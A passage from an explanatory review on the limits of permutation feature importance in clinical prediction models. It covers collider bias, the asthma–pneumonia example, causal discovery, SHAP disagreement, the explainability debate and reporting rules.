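Van Geloven and colleagues suggest two explanations, both involving respiratory disease, which was also in the model. The first is that smoking causes respiratory disease, so including the disease in the model hides part of the harm that smoking does. This would normally shrink the apparent harm without turning it into a benefit. The second is collider bias, which could make smoking look beneficial. If an unmeasured genetic factor increases the risk of both respiratory disease and death from covid-19,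 a non-smoker with respiratory disease is more likely to have that factor than a smoker with the same disease. Among people with respiratory disease, non-smokers may then seem to be at higher risk than smokers.

The way patients are selected can create an association between a predictor and the outcome even when the model includes no variable that the predictor affects. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app that attracts people who exercise little and people who have symptoms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people exercise and 1,000 do not, and that 10% of each group are infected. Half of the infected people in each group use the app. Among the uninfected, 10% of those who exercise use it, and so do 30% of those who don't.

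| Group | Infected app users | Uninfected app users | Proportion infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Do not exercise | 50 | 270 | 16% |

A model trained on the app's data would correctly predict that users who exercise are more likely to be infected. Shuffling the exercise values among users would raise the model's squared error by about 11%. But exercise has no connection to infection in the population, so advising people to exercise less would not prevent infections. Held-out data from the same app would not reveal the problem, because those users selected themselves in the same way.

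A different problem arises when the data include only treated patients. Because every patient received the treatment, its importance would be zero however many lives it saved. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 aimed to support the decision to start it.

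### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a misleading association in a clinical model comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and revisits some of the same data with a newer kind of model.

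Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner and seek help earlier. The rule that asthma predicts lower risk was therefore accurate under the care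 patients were receiving at the time. A hospital that used the rule to send patients with asthma home would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have had low mortality because of aggressive treatment. The team decided to use only models it could understand, such as logistic regression. That model also associated asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could change the coefficient for asthma.

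Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to a dataset of 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a generalized additive model with a few pairwise interactions on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a curve for each predictor and a heat map for each interacting pair, so a doctor can see where each one raises or lowers the predicted risk. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the random forest's 0.846. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

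A list of rules first revealed the asthma problem, and a set of curves revealed it again. A permutation ranking might well have hidden it. Suppose a tenth of the patients had asthma and the model correctly put their risk 5 percentage points below that of otherwise similar patients. Shuffling asthma would add 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00045 to the squared error, which is tiny compared with the outcome's variance of 0.097, so asthma would probably have appeared far down the chart. Its score would have been exactly the same if asthma had raised the risk by 5 points, so a doctor who noticed it on the chart could not have told that the model linked it to lower risk.

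A predictor's importance can also reflect a doctor's decision to order a test. Most patients in the dataset had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, because the records used 0 when nobody had measured it or staff assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Shuffling this column would remove information about both kidney function and the doctor's judgement, so some of its importance would come from the decision to order the test.

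Caruana stresses that whether the asthma pattern is right or wrong depends on how the model will be used. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want the model to use the pattern, while a hospital deciding whom to admit would not. Caruana also advises against removing asthma from the data, and prefers to keep it in a model that people can inspect and edit. One reason may be that other columns, such as wheezing, could still carry part of the pattern even if asthma were removed.

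Van Geloven and colleagues see the same risk in QRISK3, which doctors in the United Kingdom use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period. Some people may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins. A successful treatment can also distort an importance ranking by making the cause it targets look unimportant. If doctors were more likely to give statins to people with high cholesterol, and the statins worked, cholesterol would predict heart disease less well and its importance would fall.

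### A comparison with causal discovery

Causal discovery methods try to infer the arrows of a causal diagram from data. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) used two such methods to check whether important predictors are causes. The data were 33 measurements from 7,333 patients in the American All of Us study, 4,799 of whom had heart failure. The researchers focused on men. They ranked the predictors by importance in gradient-boosted trees and compared the ranking with the strength of each arrow into or out of heart failure. They do not call the importance score permutation importance, and it may be the trees' built-in measure.

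One method, NOTEARS-MLP, classed 12 predictors as causes of heart failure and 11 as effects. The rank correlation between importance and causal strength was 0.89 among the causes and 0.90 among the effects. Hou and colleagues conclude that importance reflects the strength of a relationship but doesn't distinguish causes from effects. If the method's causal diagram is right, a predictor's high importance is no evidence that it is a cause rather than an effect.

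But the diagram may well be wrong. The second method, DirectLiNGAM, assumes straight-line relationships and no hidden confounders, and it made age an effect of heart failure, which is impossible. It also made creatinine the strongest cause, while NOTEARS-MLP classed it as an effect. In the published rankings, both methods placed 22 of the same predictors but gave opposite arrow directions for nine of them. Hou and colleagues trust NOTEARS-MLP more, partly because it correctly made age a cause, but that judgement relies on medical knowledge rather than the data.

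The high correlations are also weaker evidence of causation than they seem. Both discovery methods need a continuous outcome, so Hou and colleagues replaced the diagnosis with a risk score from a neural network that used the same 33 predictors. They then dropped the patients the network had misclassified. The discovery methods were therefore partly recovering how that network used its inputs. NOTEARS-MLP also calculates causal strength from the weights of neural networks trained to predict each variable from the others, so its causal strength is itself something like an importance measure. Two such rankings would probably agree even if neither had identified any causes.

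### What would support a causal claim

A randomised trial can distinguish between the two explanations, which no importance score can do. Chance decides who receives the treatment, so severity and other confounders can't influence who that is. In the first example, a trial of a drug that lowered the marker by 2 units would find no change in organ damage. In the second, a trial of a diet that cut salt by 2 units would find that artery damage fell by 1, even though salt has an importance of zero in the model that includes blood pressure.

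A trial that gives the treatment to a random half of its patients also meets two of the conditions of Proposition 19 by design, provided the model uses only the treatment and baseline measurements. If the model were correct, the treatment's importance would be half its average squared effect. There is little reason to calculate this importance, though, because comparing the two groups' average outcomes shows the direction of the effect and its size in units a doctor can use. Randomising one treatment also doesn't give the other predictors a causal meaning. For example, lactate could rank first in a model built from trial data and still be only a sign of severe illness.

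According to Van Geloven and colleagues, ordinary prediction methods can estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option only from trial data. They note that trials tend to be small and have strict entry criteria, so researchers often have to use observational data. In that case, they recommend first choosing which treatment decision the model should support, then estimating the risk with and without that treatment. They call these estimates "predictions under interventions".

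Estimating a predictor's causal effect requires a causal diagram that readers can inspect. Analysts use the diagram to choose which variables to adjust for, meaning which ones to hold equal when comparing treated and untreated patients. According to van Geloven and colleagues, these variables must account for all the confounding and must not include consequences of the treatment, and the selection of patients must not have created collider bias. To estimate the effect of blood pressure medication in PREDICT, the analyst would need a record of earlier high blood pressure. To estimate the total effect of smoking on covid-19 deaths, the analyst would need to leave out respiratory disease. A developer who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to leave it out, because it helps to predict death.

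The diagram can be wrong, and adjusting for a poor measure of severity leaves much of the confounding in place, as the marker's remaining importance of 0.44 showed. But the diagram's assumptions are explicit, unlike those behind an importance chart offered as a list of causes, so another researcher can dispute a particular arrow or look for a missing confounder.

Importance scores can still suggest what to study. A model can scan hundreds of measurements at once and detect predictors that help some patients and harm others, which a comparison of averages would miss. Sun and colleagues found that the predictors that recurred in surgical infection models largely matched established risk factors, and they suggest using these predictors to choose inputs for future models. The first things to check about a new candidate are whether staff recorded it before the disease began, whether it could reflect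 treatment, and whether it raises or lowers the model's predicted risk. A low score is a poor reason to abandon a suspected cause, because a mediator in the model may have absorbed its effect.

The hypothesis worth testing may also be about something other than the predictor. The asthma rule suggested that fast, intensive treatment could prevent deaths among pneumonia patients without asthma who were not receiving it, and a trial could test that. The rule was not evidence that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

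## Whether an importance chart explains a clinical model

Permutation importance can't identify causes, and it doesn't establish a mechanism in any of three senses of the word. "Mechanism" can mean the model's internal computation (the steps that turn a patient's measurements into a risk), its input–output rule (the risk it gives for each combination of measurements), or the biology of the disease. Yet clinical papers often call a model "explainable" or "interpretable" because they include an importance chart, and some go on to discuss mechanisms.

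Permutation feature importance can't reveal a model's internal computation because it uses only the model's predictions. If a decision tree, a neural network and a printed table of risks all agree on the risk for any given patient, each predictor has the same importance in all three. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate line of research, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers need access to the inside of the model to do this.

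The previous section showed that a harmless marker can be important to a model. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives an example of how easily a reader can mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the patient's body. An explanation tool identifies low blood pressure as the main contributor to a patient's predicted risk of sepsis, and the doctor concludes that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. The doctor may be right, but the tool has only identified an input the model used.

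### Equal importance from opposite rules

Very different input–output rules can have the same importance score, so the score alone doesn't show which rule a model follows, even though it is computed from the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose three hospitals each have a model that predicts death from potassium alone. Each hospital has 4,000 patients, with 1,000 in each quarter of the potassium range, and its model predicts exactly the proportion who die in each quarter.

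| Potassium | Risk in hospital A | Risk in hospital B | Risk in hospital C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Second quarter | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Third quarter | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Highest quarter | 15% | 5% | 15% |

In each of the three hospitals, 2,000 patients have a predicted risk of 5% and 100 of them die, while the other 2,000 have a predicted risk of 15% and 300 die. Shuffling potassium reassigns the same two risks in the same proportions. On average, this raises the squared error from 0.0875 to 0.0925 and lowers the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.50. Any other score based on predicted risks and outcomes would also give potassium the same importance in all three hospitals.

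A doctor who saw only the importance chart could not tell whether high potassium raises the model's predicted risk, lowers it, or whether only very high and very low levels raise it. The chart also wouldn't show the potassium level at which the predicted risk changes.

Interactions can be just as hard to see. Suppose half of patients have high potassium and half, independently, take a certain heart drug. In one population, the risk of death is 2% with neither, 10% with one and 18% with both, so the two increases in risk add up. In another, the risk is 6% with exactly one and 14% with neither or both, so high potassium goes with a higher risk in patients who take the drug and a lower risk in those who don't. If a model predicts these risks exactly, potassium and the drug each have an importance of 0.0032 by squared error in both populations.

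The chart also does not explain an individual patient's predicted risk, because each score is an average over all patients. The rare finding in the earlier example could rank below a common one and still raise a patient's predicted risk from about 3% to 53%.

Other plots can show more of the model's rule. *Identifying factors and predicting mental health issues in polypharmacy elderly* used permutation importance to rank the predictors, then added partial dependence and individual conditional expectation curves. To draw a partial dependence curve for potassium, an analyst gives every patient the same potassium value, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Individual conditional expectation curves show a separate line for each patient, and lines that aren't parallel are a sign that potassium interacts with other predictors. For the three hospitals, the curve would step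 up at the first, step down at the second and form a U at the third. When predictors are correlated, both kinds of curve use unrealistic patients, as shuffling does.

### Claims in recent papers

In *An interpretable deep learning framework for predictive modeling of postoperative infections*, Wu, Luria and colleagues (2026) write that, as far as they know, theirs is the first "inherently interpretable framework" for this task. They used 25 predictors and the records of 13,718 intensive care patients, and their best model was an ensemble of neural networks with four hidden layers each. Researchers usually use "inherently interpretable" only for models that a person can follow directly, such as a small decision tree.

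The claim rests on a permutation test that compares each patient's loss before and after shuffling a predictor's values. The test is like the one by Zou, Xenakis and colleagues, but it uses the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of squared error. Wu and colleagues then retrained the model with only the significant predictors and called the result the interpretable model. It has fewer inputs, but a reader still can't follow how the hidden layers combine them.

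The importance heatmap shows in how many of ten folds each predictor was significant. Insurance type was significant in all ten for the neural networks, but this doesn't show which type they associate with more infections. Wu and colleagues write that readers should treat the importance analysis mainly as an exploratory way to identify variables. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they present the work as contributing to a deeper understanding of infection mechanisms.

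Yang, He and colleagues (2025) write in *A multidimensional data-driven approach to surgical plan optimization* that permutation importance can help "validate the model's reasoning". Their model predicts how much tumour will remain after surgery for ovarian cancer: none, up to 1 cm, or more than 1 cm. It was right for 17 of 24 test patients. Type of surgery had the highest importance, with a drop in accuracy of 0.071, followed by two kinds of immune cell, with drops of 0.013 and 0.012.

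With 24 patients, a drop of 0.071 in accuracy amounts to fewer than two patients. Yang and colleagues averaged ten shuffles, so every score must be a multiple of 1/240. The two immune cells are listed at 0.013 and 0.012, but the only multiple that could round to either figure is 3/240, or 0.0125, so their scores were probably identical. A score of 3/240 is a net three extra errors across all ten shuffles. A positive score only means that shuffling lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe these scores as "notable positive effects", but the scores don't show that patients with more of these cells were more likely to have all their tumour removed.

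Type of surgery might also rank first because it counts biopsy as a type of surgery. Of the 118 patients in the study, 20 had only a biopsy, with no attempt to remove the tumour, typically because the disease was too extensive or the patient too ill. Some tumour would almost always remain in these patients, so the predictor partly reflects the surgeon's judgement that removal was not possible. This does not help in choosing between operations.

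SHAP gave a very different ranking for the same model. Cancer stage had an average contribution of 0.433 and the blood marker CA-125 had 0.352, while type of surgery had only 0.021. Based on the SHAP values for immune cells, Yang and colleagues suggest that giving some patients an immune therapy before surgery could make complete removal more likely. But SHAP values describe how the model's prediction varies with the cell counts, so they can't show what the therapy would do. Yang and colleagues also call the study a proof of concept and say the model is not yet reliable for fine-grained surgical planning, which fits the evidence better.

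Zhang, Wu and Seo (2026), in *Exploratory Velocity-Adjusted Upper-Extremity Loading Profiles in Fastball Pitching*, word their claims about importance more carefully. They trained models to tell 47 fastballs that put low loads on the elbow and shoulder for their speed from 37 that put high loads on them, and measured permutation importance as the drop in AUROC. They state that the scores describe how the model separated the two groups and do not estimate causal effects. They also warn that the scores can be unstable in small datasets and can reflect correlations among predictors.

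Zhang and colleagues also looked at regression coefficients, because those have a direction. They put the full importance rankings in a supplementary package and based their main findings on direct comparisons of the pitches. Only two pitchers had pitches in both groups, so the researchers avoided concluding that a pitcher could lower the load by copying the low-load group.

*Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* similarly presents SHAP values as a description of how the fitted model used its inputs, and notes that they don't establish causes of mood changes or validated biomarkers.

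### Two explanations of the same model

The disagreement in the ovarian cancer study could have been due to its tiny test set. In *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues found disagreement in a far larger dataset. They used Dutch general practice records to predict which patients aged 60 or over would die within 90 days of a visit. Of 289,082 patients, 5,623 died (1.9%).

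Markus and colleagues used the lasso to choose 50 predictors, then retrained the model with only those. The final model had an AUROC of 0.78. They ranked the predictors by coefficient size, permutation importance and SHAP, averaging the importance scores over three folds of the training data.

| Rank | Coefficients | Permutation importance | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infective corneal ulcer | Infective corneal ulcer | Vascular disorder of the pelvis |
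| 2 | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Infective corneal ulcer |
| 3 | Affective psychosis | Antibiotics and similar drugs for the skin | Affective psychosis |
| 4 | Hypertensive disorder | Temozolomide | Goserelin |
| 5 | Tumour inside the chest | Tumour inside the chest | Certain calcium channel blockers |

The lists share the same top two predictors but include nine predictors in all. Goserelin, a hormone treatment used for prostate cancer, ranked fourth by SHAP, 27th by permutation importance and 45th by coefficient. Temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug, ranked fourth by permutation importance but 11th by SHAP and 13th by coefficient.

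Markus and colleagues do not find the disagreement surprising, because only permutation importance is based on the model's performance. They may have widened it by using accuracy as the score, since accuracy hardly responds to shuffling when the outcome is this rare. The permutation ranking may therefore depend on the few patients with a predicted risk near 50%. Recomputing the ranking with AUROC or squared error would show how much of the disagreement remains.

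All three methods rank the same two predictors highest, but neither is an obvious cause of death within 90 days. Markus and colleagues warn against interpreting any of the listed predictors as risk factors. An infected corneal ulcer might be a sign of general frailty, for example, or its rank might come from a handful of patients. Agreement between the methods suggests that this model gives the ulcer a lot of weight, but it doesn't explain why.

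The workshop paper *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data* (Markus et al., 2023) points out that conflicting explanations make a model less transparent to its users, which defeats the purpose of providing them. When a paper prints only one importance chart, readers can't see whether other explanations conflict with it.

### Agreement with known risk factors

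Many papers argue that a model is trustworthy because its most important predictors are known risk factors. Wu and colleagues use this argument to choose between models, preferring their neural networks partly because earlier studies had confirmed most of the networks' important predictors. They criticise XGBoost, a gradient boosting method, for missing depression as a predictor, although its AUROC was almost as high (0.787 compared with 0.799). But depression is also missing from the 15 predictors they list as significant in all ten folds for the neural networks.

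Wu and colleagues treat gender differently. An earlier study had not found that gender mattered for infections, and they present its significance in their model as a new finding. If agreement with earlier studies supports the model and disagreement counts as a discovery, no ranking could count against the model.

Agreement between an importance ranking and known risk factors is also easy to get because researchers tend to collect known risk factors. Yang and colleagues kept the established clinical predictors in their selection "due to their face validity", meaning that they looked medically sensible. Suppose 20 of 25 candidate predictors are known risk factors. Picking 15 of the 25 at random would yield 12 known risk factors on average, so the agreement would mean little unless the ranking's top 15 included clearly more than 12.

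A good model can also fail the test. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated patients so that they knew the true causes of kidney disease. In their simulation, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Older age also raises the risk. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but insulin has no effect on the kidneys. They trained the model on 20,000 patients, using only hospital patients and without diabetes as a predictor. In another 100,000 patients, it had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred.

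SHAP showed insulin as a strong sign of kidney disease, smoking as the least important predictor, and older age as lowering the risk. All three patterns were correct for these patients. The usual link between age and risk was reversed because the data covered only hospital patients, a selection effect like the one in the covid-19 app example. A doctor who rejected the model because of the age pattern would have rejected an accurate model. But the same pattern would probably lead to bad predictions for people outside hospital, so it was still worth noticing.

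A permutation chart of this model would have revealed less than the SHAP plot but looked more convincing. It would have given age a positive score without showing whether predicted risk rose or fell with age, so a reader could have counted age as a known risk factor that the model had correctly identified. A fairer test is to decide in advance which results would count against the model, then compare the direction and shape of each effect with earlier evidence from similar patients.

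Implausible predictors deserve more attention than plausible ones because a surprising predictor at the top of a chart can lead an analyst to a leaked variable or a coding error, as in the earlier examples of leakage. Analysts get no such clue from a chart full of familiar predictors, and Cinà and colleagues note that people more readily believe explanations that confirm what they already think.

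### Explanation and clinical validation

Researchers disagree about whether doctors need explanations. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 papers on whether decision support systems must be explainable to be ethically acceptable. Seventeen argued that they must be, and 27 argued that they need not be, though some of the 27 said it depends on the context. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* examined 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. The best-known advocates on each side are London, who puts accuracy first, and Floridi, who treats explainability as necessary.

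Doctors prescribe some drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Those who put accuracy first argue that a prediction model should have to pass the same kind of test, and that an explanation is at best secondary.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope in health care. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group objects mainly to explanations of single predictions, because users often can't tell whether such an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations of a whole model can be useful. Permutation importance avoids their main objection, but only because it describes the whole model and doesn't explain predictions for individual patients.

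Explanations can also create unwarranted confidence in a model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's worry that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues, who use the term "ersatz understanding" for people's feeling that they have understood a black box from an explanation added afterwards.

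Cinà and colleagues reply that developers can both explain and validate a model. They agree that explanations can't replace trials and don't show causal effects. But because trials are slow, expensive and sometimes unrepresentative, they argue that developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients. They also question the comparison with drugs, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate complex equipment such as radiography machines, so that someone understands how it can fail.

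They add that explanations of single predictions can work better for health records than for images. A doctor can compare a glucose result with everything else they know about the patient, whereas a single pixel has no medical meaning. If the model treats a laboratory result as harmless but the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a reason to distrust that prediction. This is a good argument for methods that explain single predictions, but a permutation chart can't explain them because it is the same for every patient.

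Evidence that explanations help doctors is mixed. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a review of ten studies in which five found that explanations raised clinicians' trust and three found no significant effect. The other two found that trust could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, so it would be better to measure whether doctors follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study of kidney disease models that had fully validated its explanations with clinicians, even among those that used SHAP or feature importance.

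The case for using permutation importance is therefore stronger for debugging than for building trust. It can help a developer find a suspicious column, as it did with the likely leak in the ovarian cancer screening data. It is less useful for detecting bias. A score for race doesn't show which group the model disadvantages, and even if the score is zero, the model may be using postcode or income instead. Comparing the model's errors and calibration between groups is a more direct check.

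### Reporting guidelines and regulations

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites items 12e and 14 of TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, as requiring transparent explanation and fairness evaluation. But under the checklist published in 2024, researchers only need to specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate performance (item 12e) and describe any steps they took to make the model fair (item 14). Neither item calls for an importance chart.

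Item 22 requires more. The full model must be described in enough detail, such as by giving its formula or code, for other people to calculate predictions for new patients. An importance chart could not meet this requirement. With only the chart from one of the three hospitals above, another researcher could not tell whether the model would predict a risk of 5% or 15% for a patient with high potassium.

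The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information relevant to explaining its output. The Act doesn't prescribe an explanation method. A permutation chart could be part of the documentation, but it would be little help in interpreting the output for one patient.

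The US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint transparency principles in 2024 as nonbinding guidance. Under it, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. A permutation chart shows which inputs affect performance, which is a small part of that logic.

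Regardless of what the law requires, a chart needs a note on how to read it. *From principles to practice* recommends that software and documentation using SHAP make clear that SHAP describes the model's behaviour, not causal relationships. The same note would suit a permutation chart, along with the score used, the patients it was calculated on, the number of shuffles, and a statement that the bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

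### The evidence each claim needs

Cao, Greiner and colleagues, in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, warn against interpreting importance scores as statistical measures such as odds ratios. They write that researchers usually need separate analyses, designed around a hypothesis, to interpret a model. The table applies this to lactate, and permutation importance is enough to support only the claim in the top row.

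| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| This model loses accuracy without the right lactate values | Permutation importance in held-out patients, with an interval and a named score |
| This model loses more accuracy without the right lactate values than without the right ages | An interval for the difference between the two scores, and a check for extrapolation |
| The model predicts a higher risk when lactate is higher | A curve of predicted risk against lactate, based on realistic combinations of measurements |
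| Lactate is the main reason for this patient's high predicted risk | The same patient's predictions with other plausible values of lactate and of each other predictor |
| Doctors can follow how the model calculates risk | The full formula or tree, and a test of whether doctors can use it to work out a prediction |
| Accurate prediction requires lactate | Several kinds of model, each trained again without lactate |
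| The predicted risks are accurate in this hospital | AUROC and calibration in the hospital's own patients, including the relevant subgroups |
| Patients do better when doctors use the model | A trial that compares care with and without it |
| Patients with high lactate die more often | Death rates at different lactate levels |
| Lactate causes death | A trial of a treatment that changes only lactate, or an observational analysis with a causal diagram that its authors can defend |
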